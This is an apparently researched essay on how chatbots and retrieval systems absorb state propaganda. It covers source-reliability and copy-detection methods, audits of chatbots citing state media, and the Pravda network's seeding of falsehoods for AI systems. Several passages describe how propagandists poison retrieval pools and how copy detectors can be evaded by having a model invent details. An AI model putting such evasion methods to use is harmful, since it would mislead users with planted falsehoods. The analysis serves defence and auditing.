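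The researchers varied which articles the system could search. In one setup, it searched only the media of the country whose language the question used, so a question in Russian retrieved articles from Russian outlets. In the other, it searched the pooled media of all the claimants. The researchers tested both setups with English-language articles, which governments mostly aim at foreigners, and with articles in the countries' own languages.

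They used three measures:

- **Agreement with the reference** is the share of territories for which the answer to the English question matches Wikipedia. Li and colleagues call this factuality.
- **Consistency** is the share of language pairs in which the system names the same country. If it names country A when asked in two languages and country B when asked in a third, one pair in three agrees, and the score is 33.
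- **Geopolitical bias** compares how often answers match the reference in the language of the country that controls the territory (C) and in the other claimants' languages (O). The formula is (C − O)/O. If the answers match 80% of the time in the controlling country's language and 40% in the others, the score is (80 − 40)/40, or 100%.

One country's English-language media caused the largest differences between answers in different languages. With Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, the bias score rose above 100%, meaning that answers in the controlling country's language matched the reference more than twice as often as answers in the other languages. Surprisingly, English articles had a larger effect than articles in the national languages. Articles for foreigners may be more one-sided, or models may absorb claims more readily in English. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

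Pooling all the claimants' media made every model's answers more consistent across languages and less biased. But it also gave the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which served as the reference.

A drop in agreement with Wikipedia is a loss only if Wikipedia is right. Its volunteers work under a neutrality policy and cite sources, which makes it a reasonable benchmark for many facts. But "Which country does this territory belong to?" can mean who controls the land or who has legal title to it. Russia controls Crimea, which is internationally recognised as Ukrainian. Li and colleagues note that Russian media stress control, while Ukrainian media stress legal title. A good answer would mention both, but the test required the model to name one country. A drop in agreement could therefore mean that propaganda misled the model, or that the model had switched to a different meaning of "belong".

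The pool of documents a model searches can also contain far more from one side than the other. For a separate comparison, Li and colleagues collected 215,984 English-language articles from Russia's controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukraine's. A search that takes the closest matches from such a pool may return mostly Russian articles, so the model's answers could become more consistent just because they reflect the side that published more.

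The other two models in the experiment were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All four are old. The researchers chose them to allow comparison with earlier work and have not yet repeated the test on newer models.

### Scoring sources by agreement

A developer can also take part of the choice away from the model by calculating how reliable each source is. The difficulty is that nobody has checked most sources against the truth. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability from agreement between sources. Their method puts a set of test questions to every source separately and then works as follows:

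1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and accept the answer with the highest total.
3. Score each source by the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, leaving out questions it doesn't cover.
4. Turn the score w into a new weight, Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing.

When a user later asks a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable, stops once it has found a few with relevant documents, and takes a weighted vote among them.

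This can work very well. Hwang and colleagues simulated nine sources, some right 90% of the time and the rest only 10%. Majority voting became much less accurate once more than four sources were unreliable, while their method stayed far more accurate with as many as seven. They also tested it on real claims by two politicians and a breaking-news account on X, using Google News to check them. For one politician, the method estimated a reliability of 0.175, compared with 0.165 based on fact-checkers' verdicts. For the X account, it estimated 0.66 against an actual 0.74, probably because fewer outlets had covered such recent claims.

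Agreement is a useful guide when unreliable sources make different mistakes. If most of them repeat the same falsehood, the method learns to trust them. Here is an invented example with six outlets that print whatever the ministry sends them and three that report independently. The developer uses ten test questions about one city:

- Five are routine, such as the mayor's name, and all nine outlets answer them correctly.
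- Four are about killings. The six official outlets give the ministry's false answers, and the three independent outlets give the true ones.
- One asks whether soldiers closed a hospital. All three independent outlets correctly report that they did. Only two of the official outlets mention the subject, and both deny it.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each official outlet that ignored the hospital | 1 | 8 | 8 |
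| Weight of each official outlet that denied the closure | 1 | 7.1 | 8 |
| Weight of each independent outlet | 1 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Vote on the killings, official to independent | 6 to 3 | 46.2 to 13.2 | 48 to 10.5 |
| Vote on the hospital, official to independent | 2 to 3 | 14.2 to 13.2 | 16 to 10.5 |

In round 1, the official outlets outvote the independent outlets six to three on the four questions about killings. The independent outlets win the hospital question, so they have matched the accepted answer on six of the ten questions. Their score of 0.6 gives them a weight of 9 × 0.6 − 1 = 4.4. Four of the official outlets have a perfect score and a weight of 8.

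In round 2, the two official outlets that denied the closure outweigh the three outlets that reported it, so the method drops a correct answer it had already accepted. This lowers the independent outlets' score to 0.5 and their weight to 3.5. In round 3, the same answers win again, and the weights stop changing. The official outlets' share of the total weight has risen from 67% to 82%.

The calculation worked as intended, but it rewarded agreement, which the ministry produced by sending out one text. The consequences could be worse when a user asks a real question. In most of their tests, Hwang and colleagues had the system consult only the four sources rated most reliable among those with relevant information. Here, those would all be official outlets, and the model would never see the independent reports.

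### Detecting copies

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, add a step that estimates which sources copy from others, mainly from the mistakes they share.

Suppose two outlets are each right 80% of the time, and a question has ten possible wrong answers. If the outlets work independently, the probability that both give the same wrong answer is (0.2 × 0.2)/10, or 0.004. If one of them copies 80% of its answers from the other, the probability is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.004 × 0.2, or about 0.161. A shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, while a shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2. A yes-or-no question has just one wrong answer, so a shared mistake multiplies the odds by only about four. Copying is much easier to detect from a shared mistake in an exact number or the spelling of a name, which can be wrong in many ways.

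The method then reduces the votes of likely copiers. It counts sources one at a time and multiplies each vote by the probability that the source reached its answer independently of those already counted. Suppose the six official outlets are certain to be copying one another and copy 80% of what they print. The first counts as one vote, the second as 0.2 and the third as 0.04, and all six together count as 1.25. The three independent outlets now win the questions about killings by 3 to 1.25, and also win the question about the hospital. When the system re-scores the sources, each independent outlet gets a weight of 8 and no official outlet gets more than 4.

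Dong and colleagues tested the approach on 877 online bookstores, whose author listings for 1,263 books were often wrong. On 100 books checked against their covers, a plain vote was right 71% of the time. Allowing for each store's accuracy raised this to 79%, and allowing for copying alone raised it to 83%. The full method, which also recognised similar spellings, reached 89%. Being copied was no sign of accuracy, because a vote among only the most widely copied stores was right 58% of the time.

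A ministry can choose its falsehoods and order everyone to print them, whereas bookstores copy each other's careless errors. The method is vulnerable to this because it has to decide which answers are mistakes before it can count shared ones. In the invented example, the three independent outlets also gave identical answers to all ten questions. If the system accepts the official answers in the first vote, it will treat the truth as a shared mistake and the honest outlets as copiers. Dong and colleagues warn that the method must consider copying from the first round, because a widely copied source can otherwise win the first vote and make the copying hard to detect. Even that may not be enough when the only evidence is yes-or-no answers, because the outlets within each group agree on every answer.

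The system then needs evidence from outside the answers, such as identical wording, publication times or a common owner. More detailed questions would also help, because reporters who worked separately may all say that soldiers killed people, but one may have counted 31 bodies and another 34. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that copying is also hard to detect when the original is accurate, because there are no shared mistakes to find. The survey adds that several sources may copy from one origin or through an intermediary. For example, a ministry's text might reach a foreign site through a state agency.

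### Showing the model one copy

Once a system has grouped the copies, it can show the model a single report from each group. Metales and colleagues tested this on 15,084 real news articles after inserting true and false claims into them. Without grouping, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With one report per group, it accepted 9% when the articles were direct copies and 14% when a language model had reworded them. Grouping also lowered its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of false claims fell by a similar amount, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

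Ordinary text matching misses reworded copies, so the researchers compared names, places, dates and numbers instead. They flagged a report as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details were absent from an earlier report. The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. It flagged only 17% of journalists' own rewrites of agency stories and press releases, because journalists usually add names and figures. Someone could evade the test by having a model invent such details. When phi4 did this, the test caught 74% of its rewrites, and phi4 accepted 34% of the false claims even with grouping.

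A few missed copies can undo the benefit of grouping copies together if the system merely counts groups. Suppose a detector links 92% of copies to the original and a government places ten copies. The probability that at least one goes undetected is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, and an undetected copy looks like independent confirmation. This probability rises with the number of copies, so a state with many outlets could easily fool a system that accepts any claim with two apparently separate sources. The researchers found no defence against sources that agree on a lie without copying each other's text, such as two agencies that take instructions from the same office.

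### Telling the model about copies

A simpler approach would be to leave all the documents in place and tell the model to count each source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, 2026) tested this on four recent models, using problems with exact answers. Each problem had two sources with three reports each, and any single report was right 65% of the time. They varied how much the reports from the same source depended on each other and calculated the correct probability for every case.

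Three newspapers that each add some reporting to the same press release provide more evidence than three exact copies, which should count as one report. On a scale of dependence where 0 means the reports err independently and 1 means they are copies, three agreeing reports from one source are worth about 1.7 independent reports at 0.3 and 1.3 at 0.6. An instruction to count them as one report ignores this additional evidence.

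When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases. This moved their answers from almost exactly right to about 21 percentage points off the correct probability on a typical question. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 cases, but its answers improved slightly. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when reports were independent and better when they were copies. Shao and colleagues conclude that developers should test such an instruction on the model they use.

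The prompt stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were, information that no chatbot has in practice. So the best recent models can combine dependent evidence correctly if someone supplies those numbers, but nobody could supply them for a question about Mashhad. Even a model that knows two reports are related may still count both. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this problem in medicine, where several papers can report the same clinical trial and models give them too much credit as separate support. Developers could train models to discount such reports. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) sets a mathematical target for this, in which all reports descended from one original observation count together as that one observation.

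### Languages, owners and the option to abstain

Developers could also have the system search in several languages, so that a question in English about Mashhad also retrieves pages in Persian. Li and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of this with state media, and an earlier study by several of the same researchers found that searching Wikipedia in several languages gave the most consistent answers. Both studies used the same older models. A system could also retrieve an equal number of articles from each party to a dispute, so that the side with more articles doesn't dominate. The October experiment doesn't include this variation.

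These experiments tested only indirectly the effect of showing a model who owns each outlet. Metales and colleagues gave models a table listing each report's outlet and original source, without telling them what to do with it. Llama 3.2 accepted 74% of false claims with a written note that the reports were reprints, and 42% with the table. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share fell from 79% to 49%. The table made no significant difference to phi4. It did not list who owned the outlets, so none of the models saw a label such as "owned by the interior ministry".

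Such a label, though meant as a warning, might work as a recommendation, because Schuster and colleagues found that models favour government sources. A better label would explain the conflict of interest, for example "owned by the ministry whose police are accused of the killings". Developers would need to test both versions on real cases. The label should also come from a register that the developer controls. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a claimed origin changes how much weight models give to evidence even when nothing in the text authenticates it, so a propaganda site could influence a model by calling itself a hospital association. The paper also reports that models more readily adopt an error that matches an answer they already considered plausible. State media may therefore find it especially easy to mislead a model that learned about a province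 from their coverage.

The model should also be allowed to say that the evidence doesn't settle a question. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), which proposes a way to measure conflict between retrieved passages, argues that a system that always gives one fluent answer may be less useful than one that can explain why it is uncertain.

An "unsure" option works badly if the model still sees every copy of a report. When Metales and colleagues gave phi4 this option, it chose "unsure" for 68% of false claims backed by one report but only 4% of those backed by three identical reprints. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 89% of false claims with one report, 41% with three identical reprints, and 0% with three differently worded reports.

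When told in a note that the reprints shared one source, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unsure" every time. When it could answer only "true" or "false", the same note made it reject every claim, including the true ones. A system that warns its model about copies but allows only those two answers could therefore dismiss a real killing because only one witness reported it.

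## What audits of chatbots have found

Researchers audit a chatbot by asking it questions about contested events and scoring its answers. News coverage tends to conflate three scores: how often the chatbot cites a state-controlled outlet, how often it repeats a false claim, and how often it fails to correct a false premise in the question. Suppose a user asks why protesters in Mashhad burned down a hospital, when there is no evidence that they did. If the chatbot quotes the accusation from Tasnim, a state outlet, and explains why it is doubtful, the chatbot has cited a state outlet without misleading the user. If it instead explains why crowds attack public buildings, it may cite no state outlet and say nothing false, but the user will still believe that protesters burned down the hospital.

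The same set of answers can produce very different headlines, depending on what an audit counts. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Alyukov and colleagues, covers 416 answers to questions based on Kremlin-linked claims. Of these, 34 cited the Pravda network and 21 supported a false claim, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

Demos tested chatbots on claims from Prigozhin's fake human rights group, including one that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. Nilsson-Julien reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed such claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected or debunked them in some way. Here too, a headline could use either figure.

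### How often chatbots cite state media

In October 2025, Maristany de las Casas reported that nearly 18% of 300 chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-attributed sources. The questions were split equally among three types. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for one, such as a request for sources on Ukrainian refugees plotting assassinations. The overall figure depends on the mix of questions. If 90% of users asked neutral questions and 10% demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view, the overall rate would be about 12%.

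FDD reported a much higher figure, 57%, in March 2026, after putting about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of the difference comes from which sources were counted. Maristany de las Casas counted only Russian sources, while FDD counted outlets from several countries, including Al Jazeera, which the chatbots cited for 70% of FDD's neutral questions on Gaza. FDD also counted Chinese embassies and China's foreign ministry. One of its neutral questions was "What is China's position on the Ukraine war?" Citing the ministry, the obvious source for an answer, would count as citing state-aligned media.

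FDD also ended every question with "Cite your sources", which probably produced longer lists of links than most users see.

FDD describes the 57% as a share of answers, but it may be a share of questions. If all three chatbots received every question, they gave about 540 answers. FDD says they cited Al Jazeera 52% of the time, which would be about 280 answers, but it counted only 228 Al Jazeera citations. The 52% makes sense if FDD counted a question whenever any of the three chatbots cited the network. If it calculated the 57% the same way, the average rate for a single chatbot was lower than 57%.

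*Introducing NewsBench* (May 2026) describes the largest of these audits, in which the American startup Forum AI put 3,136 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. About 15% of all answers cited a foreign state-controlled outlet, as did 35% of answers on foreign policy. Some of these citations are hard to explain by the subject of the question. For example, Claude cited China's Global Times when asked what form of government the United States has.

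| Audit | Subjects | Sources counted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maristany de las Casas | War in Ukraine | Russian state media, official channels and covert sites | 18% |
| FDD | Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan | State-aligned outlets and official bodies from several countries | 57% |
| Forum AI, all subjects | Politics, economy, health and others | Foreign state-controlled outlets | 15% |
| Forum AI, foreign policy | Foreign policy | Foreign state-controlled outlets | 35% |

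The number of links in an answer also affects these rates. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined. GPT-5 cited an average of 20 sources per conversation. Only about 2% of its rated sources had low credibility, but 15% of its conversations included a disinformation site. Perplexity cited an average of six sources, and 3.5% of its conversations included such a site.

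A chatbot can look worse just because it shows more of its sources, which explains part of that gap. If each link has a 1% chance of leading to a disinformation site, and the links are independent, an answer with 20 links has an 18% chance of including at least one such link, while an answer with six links has a 6% chance.

A chatbot can cite state-controlled outlets often and still make few factual errors. In Forum AI's audit, ChatGPT cited them in 51% of its foreign policy answers, more than any of the other three chatbots. It also made the fewest factual errors, with at least one in about 9% of its answers across all subjects. Claude had the best average score for source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained an error.

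### The Pravda network and the dispute over seeding

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims that the Pravda network had spread. According to Sadeghi, the chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported NewsGuard's view that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade people directly. *TildeOpen LLM* later cited the one-third figure to justify filtering the model's Russian training text.

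The next month, Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots supported false claims in only 5% of answers. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions or scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. Sadeghi contradicts the last criticism by describing the chatbots as repeating the claims "as fact", and outsiders can't check who is right without the answers. The two teams also tested different chatbots. Among the four in the Alyukov study, the rate ranged from 3.8% (Copilot, and Grok in Switzerland) to 13.5% (Gemini).

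Auditors disagree about what causes these results. NewsGuard argues that Russia spreads falsehoods online so that AI systems will absorb them, a tactic known as LLM grooming. Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain most of what they saw, with chatbots citing Pravda sites when hardly anyone else has written about a subject.

There is good evidence that some people intend to seed falsehoods. Sadeghi quotes John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, telling a Moscow roundtable in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". She also describes a story that Russian state media circulated about a Danish pilot, Jepp Hansen, supposedly killed while training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military denied that any such instructor existed. Before the story, the only person with that name online was an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so almost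 nothing competed with the story, and several chatbots repeated it.

The evidence for data voids comes from which questions produced Pravda links. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would affect answers on a wide range of subjects, but the 34 answers with Pravda links came almost entirely from narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because ten of the 13 questions were narrow, so about 26 of the 34 answers would have come from them even if Pravda links had been equally likely for every question. The researchers asked each question 32 times, which measures how much answers vary but adds no new subjects.

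Other audits fit the data-void explanation, though. Maristany de las Casas asked about broad subjects such as peace talks and found only two Pravda links in 300 answers. Vykopal and colleagues, who chose claims from Russian disinformation campaigns, found about 130 disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as Pravda. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, which reporters had covered thoroughly, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly blamed Russian forces.

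The two explanations are compatible, as Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues. Seeding can put a falsehood into a data void, and the lack of other sources there lets it reach a chatbot's answer. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda sites don't seem to target voids, because they translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered it. But a network that publishes so widely will fill some voids anyway. None of these audits can show whether the falsehoods entered through training or through search, since a chatbot that searches the web can pick up a story published that morning.

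The right remedy depends on why chatbots repeat false stories. Blocking Pravda sites does little if the same story is available elsewhere. Sadeghi writes that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but repeated the same narratives from other propaganda sites. If the problem is a lack of reliable pages, someone has to publish them. According to NPR, Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data.

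Alyukov and colleagues consider the risk to ordinary users small, because a chatbot is likely to repeat disinformation only when asked a very specific question about a poorly covered subject. That is reassuring for someone in Manchester who asks about NATO. But during a blackout, the number of people killed in a large city is also poorly covered, and many people will ask about it.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

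In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They asked a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?") about each narrative. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately at some point, and reach the right conclusion. A Meta AI answer with a late caveat, for example, didn't count. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

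NPR also ran the questions through four search engines, and the chatbots failed less often. The comparison counted only complete failures to challenge a falsehood. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the false story uncritically. This rule was generous to search, because one sound link anywhere on the page was enough to pass, even though a user might never open it.

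The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, but when Microsoft Bing produced a summary, it usually failed to debunk the narrative. People see these summaries without choosing to ask a chatbot, and Google users can't turn them off.

The chatbots and summaries cited state outlets about as often as the search engines did. In a contrary example from FDD, Claude cited Pravda for casualty figures in Ukraine, while Google's first 100 results for the same question included no Pravda link. NPR's comparison is better evidence because it covers every question in its test, though there were only 30. Still, Claude's failures in NPR's test involved state-aligned sources more often than its successes. The sources may have misled it, or a shortage of reliable material on those subjects may explain both the failures and the use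 of state-aligned sources.

Google objected that such questions are "rare" and unlike normal use, and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context and links. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) supports the first point. Its automated audit generated questions from a sample of documented propaganda and news items. Across five models, it found much less propaganda, and fewer citations of propaganda outlets, than earlier small audits had suggested. Both were particularly rare when the questions resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine.

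So Google is probably right that a typical user seldom meets this problem. But a rare kind of question can affect many people. If one question in 100,000 concerned a false state narrative, a service that answered a billion questions a day would get 10,000 of them. These questions would also come in clusters, because people ask about a rumour while it is spreading. Google knows how often people ask such questions but outsiders don't, so Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated usage data.

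The high score in NPR's test may also depend on how well known the falsehoods were. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reports in February 2026. Models that answered 88% to 96% of well-formed questions correctly got only 19% to 70% right when a question contained a subtle false premise. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. The model that was best at noticing false premises ranked second at giving the right answer, which suggests that the two skills are partly separate.

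Fact-checkers had already examined the stories in NPR's test, so a chatbot could sometimes find a published correction, but nobody had published one for a detail that researchers had just invented. A ministry's false statement in the first hours of a blackout is more like the invented detail, so a chatbot's record on famous propaganda is a poor guide to how it will handle such a statement.

### Mandarin, English and the languages of Europe

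Maristany de las Casas found that chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 in French and German. These small differences between European languages could easily be due to chance.

NewsGuard's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found a clearer difference between English and Mandarin. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims, which they repeated in 24% of answers in English and 33% in Mandarin. Mistral's Vibe found no credible evidence when asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, but said they had when asked in Mandarin, citing Xinhua. Stock phrases from Chinese propaganda, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", appeared in 7% of English answers and 18% of Mandarin ones.

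Half of the claims were about Taiwan and half targeted the West:

| Share of answers repeating the false claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about the West | 15% | 25% |
| Claims about Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

The subject of a question affected the rate of false answers more than its language did. Asking about Taiwan instead of the West raised the rate by 18 points in English and 13 in Mandarin. Asking in Mandarin instead of English raised it by 10 points for questions about the West and 5 for questions about Taiwan. English questions about Taiwan were therefore more likely to get a false answer than Mandarin questions about the West. Three chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, did worse in English than in Mandarin, though.

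Lin and Blachez argue that the language gap exists because Beijing's media dominate the Mandarin web, while English has more reliable reporting on the same subjects. This would also explain why the five European languages hardly differed, since all of them have a large independent press and Russia doesn't dominate publishing in any of them. Chatbots also seem to search across these languages, since the Russian sources they cited when answering Spanish and Italian questions were mostly in English. Russia publishes plenty of material for English readers, and Li and colleagues found that its English-language state media cover international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine.

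But dominance by a state can't be the whole explanation. Sadeghi cites tests by The Times of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially prone to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. No authoritarian government dominates publishing in those languages, but they have relatively few speakers and little text, so a network that translates automatically can produce a noticeable share of the pages on a subject. A shortage of independent text seems to be enough to make chatbots cite such a network, whether the shortage comes from censorship or a small population.

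Taiwan also complicates the explanation. Its free press publishes in Mandarin and would surely have covered a petition with eight million signatures. The chatbots' search tools may have ranked Taiwanese sites too low, or the sites' editors may have ignored a story they considered absurd. Lin and Blachez didn't test either possibility. Training data and developers' tuning may also contribute.

The European and Chinese results also measure different things. Maristany de las Casas counted citations and NewsGuard counted false answers, so chatbots might repeat Russian falsehoods more often in Italian than in German even if their citations were the same. A better test would put the same claims to the same chatbots in all these languages and add languages such as Persian and Uyghur, in which censorship or exile affects much of what people can read.

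Chatbots seem to make ordinary mistakes everywhere. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, describes tests by journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. The journalists found that chatbots routinely misrepresented the news in every language they tested.

### Gaps in the tests

NewsGuard chooses claims for its audits because they are false, so a chatbot that called every claim false would get a perfect score, even though it would also deny a real massacre. This matters most where authorities control information, because a true report there often looks like a rumour when it comes from one witness and the government denies it. To detect excessive doubt, auditors would have to include true claims that were just as poorly documented when they first appeared. The questions based on BBC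 reports have true answers, but they concern events that a large newsroom had already covered.

Many of the comparisons are fragile because they rest on small samples. Lin and Blachez report that Meta's chatbot was 2.5 times as likely to repeat a false claim in Mandarin as in English, but it did so in only five of 20 answers in Mandarin and two of 20 in English. Chatbots' answers also vary when the same question is repeated. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions, Gemini changed whether it supported the false claim in 17% of cases, while the other three chatbots did so in 3% to 4%. An auditor who asks each question once can mistake that variation for a difference between languages or companies.

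The products also change while auditors test them. While FDD collected answers over six weeks in 2025, OpenAI released a new model and Claude began to credit some answers to "general knowledge" instead of naming a source. A chatbot's settings can also affect which sources it cites. In the test by Vykopal and colleagues, low-credibility sites made up 2.2% of GPT-5's rated sources in its ordinary mode but 0.4% when it reasoned before answering.

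Some auditors test models through an API, the interface that software developers use, because a program can then ask thousands of questions. The results may not apply to the app. When FDD compared the two, models cited Al Jazeera for 45% of questions on Gaza through the API and 70% in the app. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that tested models through the API, acknowledges it can't tell which version people are using. Mistral made a similar objection to the Demos test, which used Mistral's raw model without the search and reasoning tools in the company's own product.

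It is hard to establish trends from audits of chatbots. NewsGuard (2025) reported that the rate at which chatbots spread false claims rose from 18% to 35% in a year. Both the models and the false claims in the news had changed over that time, so the increase may not mean that chatbots got worse.

Most of the auditors, not only NewsGuard, have something to gain from bad results. The broadcasters behind the EBU's tests compete with chatbots for audiences. Forum AI wants to become the industry's outside examiner, and The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that it graded the answers with its own AI model. The company says its AI judges agree with its experts 86% of the time, so many of the 12,542 grades could be wrong. Governments have interests too. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a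 ranking from a language institute sponsored by the Estonian government, which scores models on whether they take positions on subjects that Russia uses in its "strategic narratives".

An audit can be right even if the auditor has an interest in the result, and the AI companies that dispute these findings have interests too. Readers can trust an audit more if they can see its questions and answers. FDD and Maristany de las Casas printed all their questions, so anyone can see that some of them invite chatbots to cite a government. NewsGuard keeps its database of false claims private.

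The biggest gap is that none of these audits reports testing chatbots on the kind of mistake that exile groups, Western officials and reputable newspapers have made, such as the false report of Hyon Song-wol's execution or the claims about Iraq's mobile weapons laboratories. NewsGuard, Demos and FDD all looked for the influence of governments that oppose the West, or of outlets that FDD considers aligned with them. A chatbot that treated every Western newspaper and exile group as reliable could do very well on their tests. The audits also don't show how well chatbots handle disputed death tolls. FDD asked for the latest casualty figures in Gaza and Ukraine, but it scored only the citations, not the accuracy of the figures.
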